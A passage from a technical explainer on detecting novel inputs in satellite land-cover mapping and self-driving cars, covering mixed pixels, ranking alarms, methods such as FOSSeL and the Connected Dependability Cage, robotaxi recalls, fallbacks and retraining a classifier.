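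The operator can often skip the group test, because the image file usually records the sensor, date and location. If the classifier was trained only on summer images from Europe, a simple rule can flag a winter image from Peru. The group test is more useful for changes that the file does not record, such as haze or a camera slightly out of focus.

### Mixed pixels at class borders

A satellite sensor records one value per band for each pixel. If pixels are 10 metres wide, many pixels along a lakeshore cover both water and trees. If the water reflects 2% of near-infrared light and the trees reflect 40%, a pixel that is half water and half trees records 21%. That value matches neither class and may be closer to a third, such as bare soil.

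Both main kinds of novelty score tend to flag a pixel that covers two known classes, even though nothing on the ground is new. Softmax confidence falls because the classifier splits probability between the two classes, and the distance from each class mean is large because the pixel's features lie between the two clusters.

The share of border pixels depends on the resolution. A square field 100 metres wide covers 10 × 10 pixels in an image with 10-metre pixels, and 36% of them lie along its edge. With 1-metre pixels, it covers 100 × 100, and about 4% lie along the edge. Border pixels are therefore the biggest problem in coarse images of small fields.

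Standard tests can understate false alarms. Pereira, dos Santos and Najman (2026), in *Few-Shot Open-Set Hyperspectral Pixel-Wise Classification with Spatial Aware Label Propagation*, ignore unlabelled pixels, as is usual, because nobody can tell whether these are known or unknown. They found that unlabelled pixels often lie between the clusters of the known classes, and think that many are mixed or border pixels. The test therefore omits many of the pixels most likely to raise false alarms, and a map made with the same threshold may have far more false alarms than expected from the published figures.

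One remedy is to ignore alarms within a pixel of the border between two predicted classes. This keeps alarms inside a large solar park but removes those on a new road, which may be only one or two pixels wide. A more selective remedy is to check whether a mixture of the two neighbouring classes could explain the pixel's value. A mixture of half water and half trees explains a value of 21% but not one of 60%. Estimating such mixtures is called spectral unmixing. Pereira and colleagues leave it out of their method but expect that accounting for mixed pixels could make results more robust.

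A Dirichlet prior network could also help, since it should assign high precision to mixed pixels and low precision to novel ones. But it would need mixed pixels in the known training data, and annotators often leave them unlabelled.

### From a million alarms to a short list

A tile of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels has 100 million pixels. If nearly all of them show known land cover, a novelty detector with a 1% false-alarm rate wrongly flags about a million. Suppose the tile also contains a new 20-hectare solar park. With 10-metre pixels, the park covers 2,000 of them, and if the detector catches 60%, it flags 1,200. Only about one in 800 flagged pixels then shows the solar park.

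Nobody can check a million flagged pixels one by one, but software can join neighbouring ones into regions that are few enough to check. If false alarms fell at random, this grouping would solve the problem, because the chance of at least 13 false alarms among the 25 pixels of a given 5 × 5 block would be about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. Most 5 × 5 blocks inside the solar park would contain at least 13 flagged pixels.

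In real images, false alarms cluster along shorelines, in cloud shadows and across entire fields planted with an unusual variety. Suppose the million pixels form 20,000 regions of 50 pixels on average. An analyst who needs ten seconds per region would take about 56 hours to check them all. In an hour and a half, the analyst could check only 540, so the order in which the regions are listed matters more than how many there are.

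The obvious ways to rank the regions have different weaknesses:

- Area puts the solar park near the top, but it also favours large harmless fields over a single collapsed building.
- The average novelty score favours strange materials over new arrangements of familiar ones, such as a settlement of tents among ordinary roofs.
- Compactness moves thin strips along borders down the list, together with new roads and canals.
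- Persistence across images from different dates removes clouds and their shadows but leaves shorelines.

The choice should depend on the map's purpose. After an earthquake, a small region in a town should be examined before a large one in a forest. A tester can then count how many of the regions known to be novel appear among the first 540. This count reflects the analyst's experience better than an AUROC computed over pixels. Pixel averages also give large objects too much weight, as in the road-scene example of the trailer and the brick.

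To set the threshold, the engineer should hold out whole images, preferably from several regions and seasons. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, as successive video frames are, so a thousand held-out pixels from one field are weak evidence about false alarms elsewhere.

### Ten labelled pixels per class

Software can also form the regions before computing any score. Pereira and colleagues do this in FOSSeL, their method for hyperspectral images. A hyperspectral sensor records up to hundreds of narrow bands of light instead of three or four, so it can separate materials that look the same in an ordinary photograph. Labels are scarce because it often takes a specialist to assign them, and FOSSeL needs only 5, 10 or 15 labelled pixels for each known class. It works as follows:

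1. A network learns features from the image without labels. Training rewards it for giving similar features to overlapping patches while keeping the features varied across the image.
2. Another algorithm divides the image into small regions of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
3. The software links each region to its neighbours and computes how far apart their features are.
4. The labels spread from the few labelled pixels to the other regions.
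5. Regions with weak support for every known class become "unknown".

In the first step, the network trains on the same image it will later map, including any unknown land cover in it. This works for mapping because the mapmaker already has the image and has time for the roughly 33 hours of training. A car could not train this way on a sign it has not yet encountered.

Pereira and colleagues tried three ways to spread the labels. In SimProp, each region repeatedly takes a weighted average of its neighbours' class shares:

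$$P^{(t+1)} = T\,P^{(t)}, \qquad T_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}}{\sum_k W_{ik}}, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}$$

Here $P$ holds the class shares of every region, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the features of neighbouring regions $i$ and $j$. The labelled regions keep their labels throughout. A region is marked unknown if its largest final share is below 0.6, or below 0.7 with 15 labelled pixels per class. KNNProp does the same but links regions with similar features wherever they lie in the image. CSProp gives each region the label of the closest labelled region, measured along the links, and marks it unknown if that distance is above the average for the image.

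The rules have predictable weaknesses. Suppose a solar park forms one region surrounded by four regions of maize, each at a feature distance of 9. Every link has a weight of 0.1, but dividing by the total turns each weight into 0.25, so the park is classified as 100% maize. As in softmax, the division removes the evidence that the park resembles none of its neighbours. CSProp keeps the distance, but some regions almost always lie above the average, so it would report unknown land cover even in an image that has none.

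The tests used three well-known scenes, with three or four classes hidden in each. The table gives the H-score for ten labelled pixels per class. The H-score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on known pixels and the share of unknown pixels detected, so it is high only if both are high. CACL is a recent network that does learn from the labels.

| Scene | SimProp | KNNProp | CSProp | CACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
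| Indian Pines (farmland) | 75.4% | 70.4% | 41.4% | 71.5% |
| Kennedy Space Center (wetland) | 91.9% | 76.2% | 78.3% | 37.4% |
| Salinas (vegetable fields and vineyards) | 66.6% | 85.4% | 83.2% | 57.5% |

FOSSeL did best on all three scenes, but the best variant depended on the scene, and an operator could not tell in advance which to choose. The thresholds also came from trials on these same scenes with the hidden classes included, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. On Indian Pines, SimProp detected roughly 92% of the unknown pixels but labelled only 64% of the known ones correctly. The unknown classes there are also tiny, and one of them, oats, has only 20 labelled pixels according to Huang and Hu.

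The H-score shows a failure that ordinary accuracy does not. HyperCASR, another recent method in the comparison, labelled 94.6% of the known pixels at Kennedy Space Center correctly but had an H-score of only 6.4%, which means it found about 3% of the unknown ones.

#### The price of grouping first

Grouping reduced the Kennedy Space Center image from 314,368 pixels to 4,651 regions, and the time for KNNProp from almost 40 minutes to 4 seconds. But every pixel in a region gets the same label, so if a region includes both a known and an unknown class, the unknown part may be missed. Pereira and colleagues saw this with an older method, the Watershed Classifier, whose H-score on this image was 86.4% with single pixels and zero with regions.

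Smaller regions are purer, but they did not always help. When the same image had 8,207 regions, neighbours differed so little that known labels spread into unknown areas, and KNNProp's H-score fell almost to zero at a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.7 brought the score back to 55%. Engineers who change the region size therefore have to set the threshold again.

Scoring the pixels first and grouping the flagged ones afterwards avoids the mixed regions, but it takes more computation and produces more isolated false alarms. This order is probably safer for objects only a few pixels wide.

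### Models that name what they find

An analyst can work through a list of regions faster if each has a suggested name. *OSDA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of large pre-trained model to suggest these names. SAM2, a general segmentation model, outlines regions without naming them. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on outlines from land-cover maps, with the class names removed. A vision-language model with 7 to 12 billion parameters then assigns each region a type of land use and writes a description of it.

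Such a model can name things that are missing from the map's legend, which no novelty score can do. But Chen and colleagues cite evidence that vision-language models often give unknown objects one of the names the user supplies. Their own procedure runs some risk of this, because the model must choose a broad category from the Chinese land-use standard, even if none fits, before it can describe what is in the image.

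Professional analysts judged whether the names were right, while another AI model, GPT-4o, scored how natural and informative the descriptions were. GPT-4o's scores don't measure accuracy, so a fluent, detailed description of a gravel pit would score well even if the image showed a solar park.

Foundation models for Earth observation, which learn general features from very large image collections, may improve novelty detection. Li and colleagues' finding that broader pre-training generally helps detection suggests this, although they used everyday photographs. Almansour and Tonguz cite EarthShift, a 2026 benchmark, as a sign that even models built for Earth observation perform unevenly across different kinds of shift. Tests of novelty detection are also improving, with new benchmarks such as *OpenEarthSensing* (2025), which is large and has finely divided classes.

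A foundation model also changes which images score as unusual. Its pre-training data probably included thousands of solar parks, so an image of one may get a low score even though the legend has no class for it. The engineer should therefore use the model's features to measure the region's distance from the legend's classes, and leave the vision-language model and the analyst to identify what the region shows.

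## Acting on an alarm and updating the classifier

An alarm only stops the system from using a label. The system then needs a fallback, something else to do instead, and a poor one can be worse than using the label. The right fallback depends on what the label was for and how much time is left to act.

### Fallbacks in a car

The mildest fallback is to ignore the label and keep the last valid value. A car in an 80 zone that detects an unfamiliar sign continues at 80. This is safe if the sign points to a museum, but if it sets a new limit of 60, the car behaves as it would have after misreading the sign as 80. The old value also stops being valid when the car turns onto another road. For turn signals, the last value is of little use because a lamp that was off a second ago may be on now. It is better to treat the other driver's intention as unknown and leave a larger gap.

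A system that can place a new sign under its parent type can respond more specifically. If the sign is a new speed limit, for example, the car can slow to a cautious speed for that kind of road. Ruiz and Serrat's network often chose the wrong parent on their more varied collection of signs, so the car should use the parent type only to drive more cautiously.

Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives every other fallback more time, but it may not be enough. In May 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, after an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but only slowed down and drove on.

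Handing over control requires a driver who is awake and able to understand the situation within seconds, so it isn't an option for robotaxis, which have no driver. Greer and Trivedi propose asking the driver to take over when the scene as a whole is novel, because a measure such as time to collision oversimplifies situations like a construction worker guiding traffic around a site. Their approach could also give the driver more warning, since a scene can look strange well before a collision is near.

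A remote operator can interpret scenes that the software can't, but operators make mistakes too. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one such mistake in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash.

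The car was already stopped in a safe place and the question contained the correct label, but the operator's wrong answer made things worse. A stricter rule could require a second operator to agree before a car passes something that may be a loading school bus, because a wrong "no" is far more harmful than waiting another half minute.

Stopping is the last resort, and whether it is safe depends on where the car stops. A lorry at 90 km/h whose driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 100 metres to stop. If the stopped car comes into view 80 metres ahead, the lorry hits it at about 50 km/h.

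A stopped car can also block other people. In June 2026 an empty car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard and stopped. It then reversed out under remote guidance, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which lists impeding first responders among the risks. Pulling over to a safe place avoids both problems, but it takes longer than braking and requires the car to perceive the roadside correctly.

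### When the alarm comes too late

If the fallback is to stop, the distance $d$ to the hazard at the moment of the alarm must satisfy

$$d \ge v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $t$ the delay before it brakes and $a$ the rate of braking.

In this example, a car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) towards a new design of sign, which means that the car's lane is closed 150 metres past the sign. The camera can read the sign from 60 metres away and the alarm needs half a second of video, so it fires 196 metres before the closure. The response times and braking rates below are assumptions.

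| Response | Time | Distance travelled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver takes over, no braking before that | 8 s | 222 m | 26 m into the closed lane |
| Remote operator answers, no braking before that | 10 s | 278 m | 82 m into the closed lane |
| Gentle braking to a stop (2 m/s²) | 13.9 s | 193 m | Stops 3 m short |
| Hard braking to a stop (6 m/s²) | 4.6 s | 64 m | Stops 132 m short |
| Gentle braking until the driver takes over | 8 s | 158 m | 38 m left, at 42 km/h |

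The alarm is correct in every row, but it is useless in the first two. Gentle braking makes the handover work, because the driver takes control at 42 km/h with some road left. Hard braking leaves the most room ahead, but it also gives any vehicle behind the least room.

A slower alarm leaves fewer of these options. If it fires three seconds after the car has passed the sign, 67 metres remain and hard braking is the only option left. After another two and a half seconds, the car is in the closed lane. Waiting for more frames reduces false alarms, as explained in the section on thresholds, but it also delays the alarm. An engineer should therefore choose the fallback first, work out how long it takes, and then decide how many frames the alarm can wait for.

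### Fallbacks for maps

A map usually isn't needed immediately, so milder fallbacks are possible. The simplest is to leave the patch unclassified, which is safe as long as users can see that the label is missing. If a program adds up a region's cropland and treats blanks as zero, withholding labels for 5% of that cropland lowers the reported total by 5%, which might be a bigger error than the labels would have caused. The map therefore needs an "unclassified" class with its own reported area.

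Queueing a patch for an analyst works if the analyst reaches it before someone needs the map. If rescue teams leave in two hours and each patch takes ten seconds to check, one analyst can check 720 patches. The map should mark the rest as doubtful rather than leave them blank, because a blank street could easily be mistaken for an undamaged one.

Requesting another image helps when the cause of the alarm is temporary, such as haze, a cloud's shadow or a freshly ploughed field. A solar park will look just as unfamiliar a week later, so the operator needs a sharper image or a different sensor, which might show the rows of panels. Clouds also lengthen the wait for a new satellite image. If a satellite returns every five days and half of its passes are cloudy, the next clear image takes ten days on average. A drone can fly lower and take another picture within a minute.

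### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) assigns different fallbacks to different alarms. The design, from Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, combines two monitors on the car with a remote control centre.

The function monitor compares the lists of objects that several AI models produce from different sensors, such as a camera and a lidar. If one model's output differs too much from the others' on an object's class, distance or size, the system leaves that model out and combines the outputs of the rest.

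The anomaly monitor uses autoencoders and related networks to detect camera images unlike the training data. Its alarm switches the car to perception software that contains no AI. This software groups laser points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as a rectangle for a vehicle and a cylinder for a pedestrian. The car can then continue under restrictions or come to a controlled stop.

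If neither response is enough, the control centre takes over. An operator can change the car's driving mode, trigger an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send someone to it. The car gets control back only when the operator confirms that the problem is over.

The non-AI fallback suits obstacles better than signs. Shapes fitted to laser points can show that a disc stands on a post beside the road, but not what is printed on it. A car that encounters a new sign would still have to slow down or request human help.

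#### Two scenes in a parking lot

Aslam and colleagues tested each monitor separately on a Volkswagen ID.3. In the first scene, they placed a box in the road with a poster of a car stuck to it. The camera model labelled the poster a truck, while the lidar model gave it no class. As the ID.3 approached, the function monitor detected the conflict and triggered an emergency stop. Stopping was sensible because a majority vote can't resolve a disagreement between two models, and the box was a real obstacle.

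In the second scene, a person lay in the middle of the road. The anomaly monitor raised an alarm, the car made an emergency stop and the system recorded the scene. Aslam and colleagues retrained the perception model on the recording and repeated the scene. This time the model recognized a pedestrian, and the monitor did not raise an alarm or stop the car.

The second run shows the whole update loop working once, on the scene that supplied the training data, so it does not show that the model would recognize another person lying on another road. After the update, the ordinary driving software also has to stop for the person without help from the monitor. And a person lying down is a known class in an unfamiliar posture, which is easier to retrain for than a class the model has no label for.

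Aslam and colleagues call the trials qualitative and report no detection or false-alarm rates. They have not yet tested the most distinctive part of the design, the switch to the non-AI software.

#### A patent application from Amazon

Amazon has applied for a patent on an invention with a similar aim. *Amazon 自駕車新專利* (2026), a July article from the Taiwanese technology site TechNews, reports that the invention is meant to make a self-driving system report when it meets something on the road that it has never encountered. The article compares the problem to chatbots that give a wrong answer and apologize only after the user corrects them. The patent application is not evidence that the method works or that Zoox's cars use it.

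### Do the robotaxi recalls involve novelty?

Waymo has filed a series of recalls since December 2025. The evidence only partly supports attributing them to cars meeting something they had never learned.

| Recall | Stated problem | Was it novelty? |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | The car judged that it was impeding the bus | No |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | The car detected the water but only slowed | No |
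| Freeway construction, June 2026 | Wrong priorities "and/or" failure to recognize the zone | Possibly, in part |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Poor recognition and avoidance of closed lanes | Possibly, in part |
| Police directing traffic, November 2026 | The car did not stay stopped for hand signals | Unclear |

The clearest case is the recall described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It covers 3,067 vehicles whose software would yield to a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The software had inferred that the car might be blocking the bus and should move out of its way. It had recognized the bus, so there would have been no novelty to trigger an alarm.

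The June recall comes closest to the running example of a new sign. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six events in Phoenix in April in which its cars did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. The signs may have had an unfamiliar design, but it is equally possible that the detector never picked them out or that the classifier misread a design it knew. The filing also describes seven cars that drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco in May, but its "and/or" wording leaves open whether recognition failed at all.

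Waymo's remedy covered both explanations. The updated software recognizes construction zones better and gives them higher priority over other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in such a zone. This is a good use of uncertain evidence because a mild response does little harm if the detection is wrong.

The problem came back, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, and adds that Waymo had changed its software on 6 November, three days before the last incidents. Recognition was apparently part of the trouble,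 but five months after the June recall, lanes closed with cones were a weakness the developers already knew well.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan suggests that the recall over police hand signals arose because driving software can't always interpret novel situations. One example is a car that tried to pass a police patrol weaving across the lanes to hold back traffic. This is a journalist's reading, not a cause Waymo stated. It may well be right, but a police car is a known class and only its behaviour was unusual, so a novelty score computed from the classifier's output would probably have been low.

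These recalls are little evidence of how often novel classes endanger anyone, but they are more informative about fallbacks. In the flood and freeway cases, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive before it had a lasting repair. It kept them away from flood-prone roads from the day of the flood incident, and in November it stopped using freeways nationwide after California had banned it from freeways in the state. Such restrictions don't require a detector, but they also prevent every trip the cars would have handled correctly.

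### False alarms and the off switch

If drivers can switch an alarm off, its detection rate in practice depends on whether they leave it on. With the sensitive threshold from the earlier rarity calculation, a driver would hear about 530 false alarms before the first genuine one, which would take more than ten weeks for someone who drives an hour each working day.

If drivers who keep the alarm on meet as many new signs as the others, the detection rate across all cars is the alarm's rate multiplied by the share of drivers who leave it on. Suppose 40% of drivers would keep on a sensitive alarm that catches 95% of new signs, and 90% would keep on a strict one that catches 60%. Across all cars, the sensitive alarm then catches 38% of new signs and the strict one 54%. The shares are invented, but they show how a more sensitive alarm can catch fewer signs overall because more drivers switch it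 off. Wrong information has the same effect as false alarms. A driver whose car shows the wrong limit at a quarter of speed-limit changes, as the MG did in Thatcham's test, has little reason to listen to its speed warnings.

Much of the nuisance is avoidable, because the car can log an alarm silently unless the driver has something to do.

The system can also check fewer objects. Aslam and colleagues compare their models only within a zone around the car that grows with speed and braking distance and bends with the steering angle. They do this partly because comparing every distant object would cause frequent irrelevant alerts. A sign classifier could similarly ignore signs that face another road.

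Remote operators can't switch the system off, but they may get more alarms than they have time to answer. If 4,488 cars were driving at once and each sent ten alarms an hour, answering them at 30 seconds each would keep 374 people busy without a break. At one alarm per car every five hours, seven or eight people would be enough. Staff who have just dismissed a hundred false alarms may also expect the next one to be false. The operator's screen should therefore show why the alarm fired, and occasional test alarms with a known answer can show whether staff are still checking alarms carefully.

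### From an alarm to a new class

Each input that raises an alarm is also a candidate for training the next version of the classifier. The update has five steps, and mistakes in later steps can undo the benefit of earlier ones.

#### Log and group

A car can't keep everything it records. Aslam and colleagues put their project's sensor data at about 33 gigabytes per kilometre, so an hour at 50 km/h produces about 1,700 gigabytes. Saving only the 100 metres around each of ten alarms takes 33 gigabytes. The log for each alarm should also contain the position, the label, all the scores, the software version and the fallback that followed, so that someone can later judge whether the alarm was useful.

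Grouping similar images saves work, and the number of places in a group matters more than the number of alarms. One faded sign on a busy road might cause 500 alarms as 500 cars pass it, while a new sign design might cause only 40, spread over 12 junctions. Sorting the groups by number of places instead of alarms puts the new design first.

#### Choose what to label

People can label only a fraction of the log. With one novel sign per 10,000 images, a thousand images that set off the strict alarm described earlier would contain about 57 novel signs on average, compared with 0.1 in a thousand images chosen at random.

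Lyu and Beksi (2026), in *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification*, tested a way of choosing images to label when known and unknown classes are mixed together. They start with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool, and repeat the following steps:

1. A first network learns to give labelled images low energy. It treats a fixed share of the pool, the images with the highest energy, as probably unknown and learns to push their energy up further.
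2. The system discards every pool image whose energy is above a threshold.
3. A second network ranks the remaining images by $U(x) + \beta E(x)$, where $U$ is the entropy of the softmax shares, $E$ is the energy and $\beta$ sets the balance between them.
4. A person labels the images at the top of the list, and both networks train again.

Lyu and Beksi report better classification and more efficient use of labels than earlier methods on three photograph datasets and one dataset of three-dimensional shapes. The gain comes from using fewer labels on unknown classes, which are the classes a sign alarm needs to find. An engineer looking for new signs could keep the first network and label the images it rejects. Those images would need checking, because the first step treats some images as unknown even if the pool contains only known signs.

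A new design of 60 sign that the classifier labels as an 80 with full confidence is hard to find in either pile. Its energy and entropy are both low, so it passes the first network, and the second puts it at the bottom of the list. The road authority's announcements are a better source, because once the authority publishes a new design, someone can search the recordings from the places where it now stands.

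Greer and Trivedi choose whole scenes by how much they differ from those already collected. A car that crosses the same junction every day soon gains little from recording it again. They prefer novelty to uncertainty as a criterion because different parts of a driving system are uncertain about different scenes, while a novel scene can be useful to several parts. They also cite research that found typical examples help most when there are few labels and unusual ones become useful later. For a new sign, that suggests labelling clear daytime pictures first, then those where the sign is half hidden or covered in snow.

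The label has to include the sign's name and the information the planner needs: what the sign requires, where the requirement begins and which vehicles it applies to.

#### Retrain

Updating the classifier with only pictures of the new sign tends to make it worse at recognizing familiar signs, so the engineer mixes old and new pictures. If there are 200 pictures of the new sign and 10,000 of each familiar one, the engineer may have to repeat the new pictures during training. The engineer should keep pictures from some of the new sign's locations out of training and use them as a test.

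If the classifier was trained with outlier exposure and the outliers included drawings or foreign versions of a 60 limit sign, the network has been trained to give low confidence on this sign. The engineer has to remove those images from the outlier set before adding "limit 60" as a class.

#### Recompute the threshold

After a new class is added to the classifier, the old alarm threshold no longer fits. A network trained only on 50 and 80 speed-limit signs could identify an 80 from a few features. Once it must also distinguish 80 from 60, its confidence on real 80 signs might drop from 0.99 to 0.93, although it still labels them correctly. An alarm set to fire below 0.95 would then go off at ordinary 80 signs across the country.

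The engineer recalculates any class means and sets the threshold again on held-out pictures, which must now include the new sign. Otherwise, nobody will notice if the car still raises an alarm at the sign it has just learned.

#### Retest the old classes

Overall accuracy can hide a large drop in one class after an update. With 51 classes of equal size, a fall in accuracy on "limit 80" from 98% to 88% lowers the overall figure by only 0.2 percentage points, and a slight improvement in other classes would offset it. The tester should compare each class's accuracy before and after the update, starting with the classes that resemble the new one. The tester should also repeat the leave-class-out tests, because a classifier that has learned the 60 limit may now label the next unfamiliar speed limit as 60.

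When an update adds a sign to the classifier, testing its labels is not enough. The update also needs the same simulated and recorded drives as any other release, including drives past the new sign. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The features that caused the fault had been in earlier software without causing it. The first known incident followed on 22 September, and Waymo had received 12 citations by the time the repair had reached every car on 17 November.
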